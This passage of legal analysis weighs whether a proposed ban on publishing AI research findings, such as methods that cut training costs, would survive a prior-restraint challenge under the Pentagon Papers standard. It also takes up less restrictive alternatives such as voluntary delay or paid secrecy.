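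The most serious legal objection is that a listing is still a prior restraint. Court review and a six-month limit make it fairer, but a judge applying the Pentagon Papers standard would ask whether disclosure would surely cause direct and immediate damage. A disclosure that halves the cost of training does not meet that standard unless someone is about to use the savings to build a dangerous model.

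The redrafted ban would work best when a scientist or company reported a discovery to the agency before publishing it. In many of those cases the agency could ask the author to wait, as the flu board did, or offer to pay for secrecy under a contract. A challenger would propose both as less restrictive alternatives, and the government would have to show why neither was enough.
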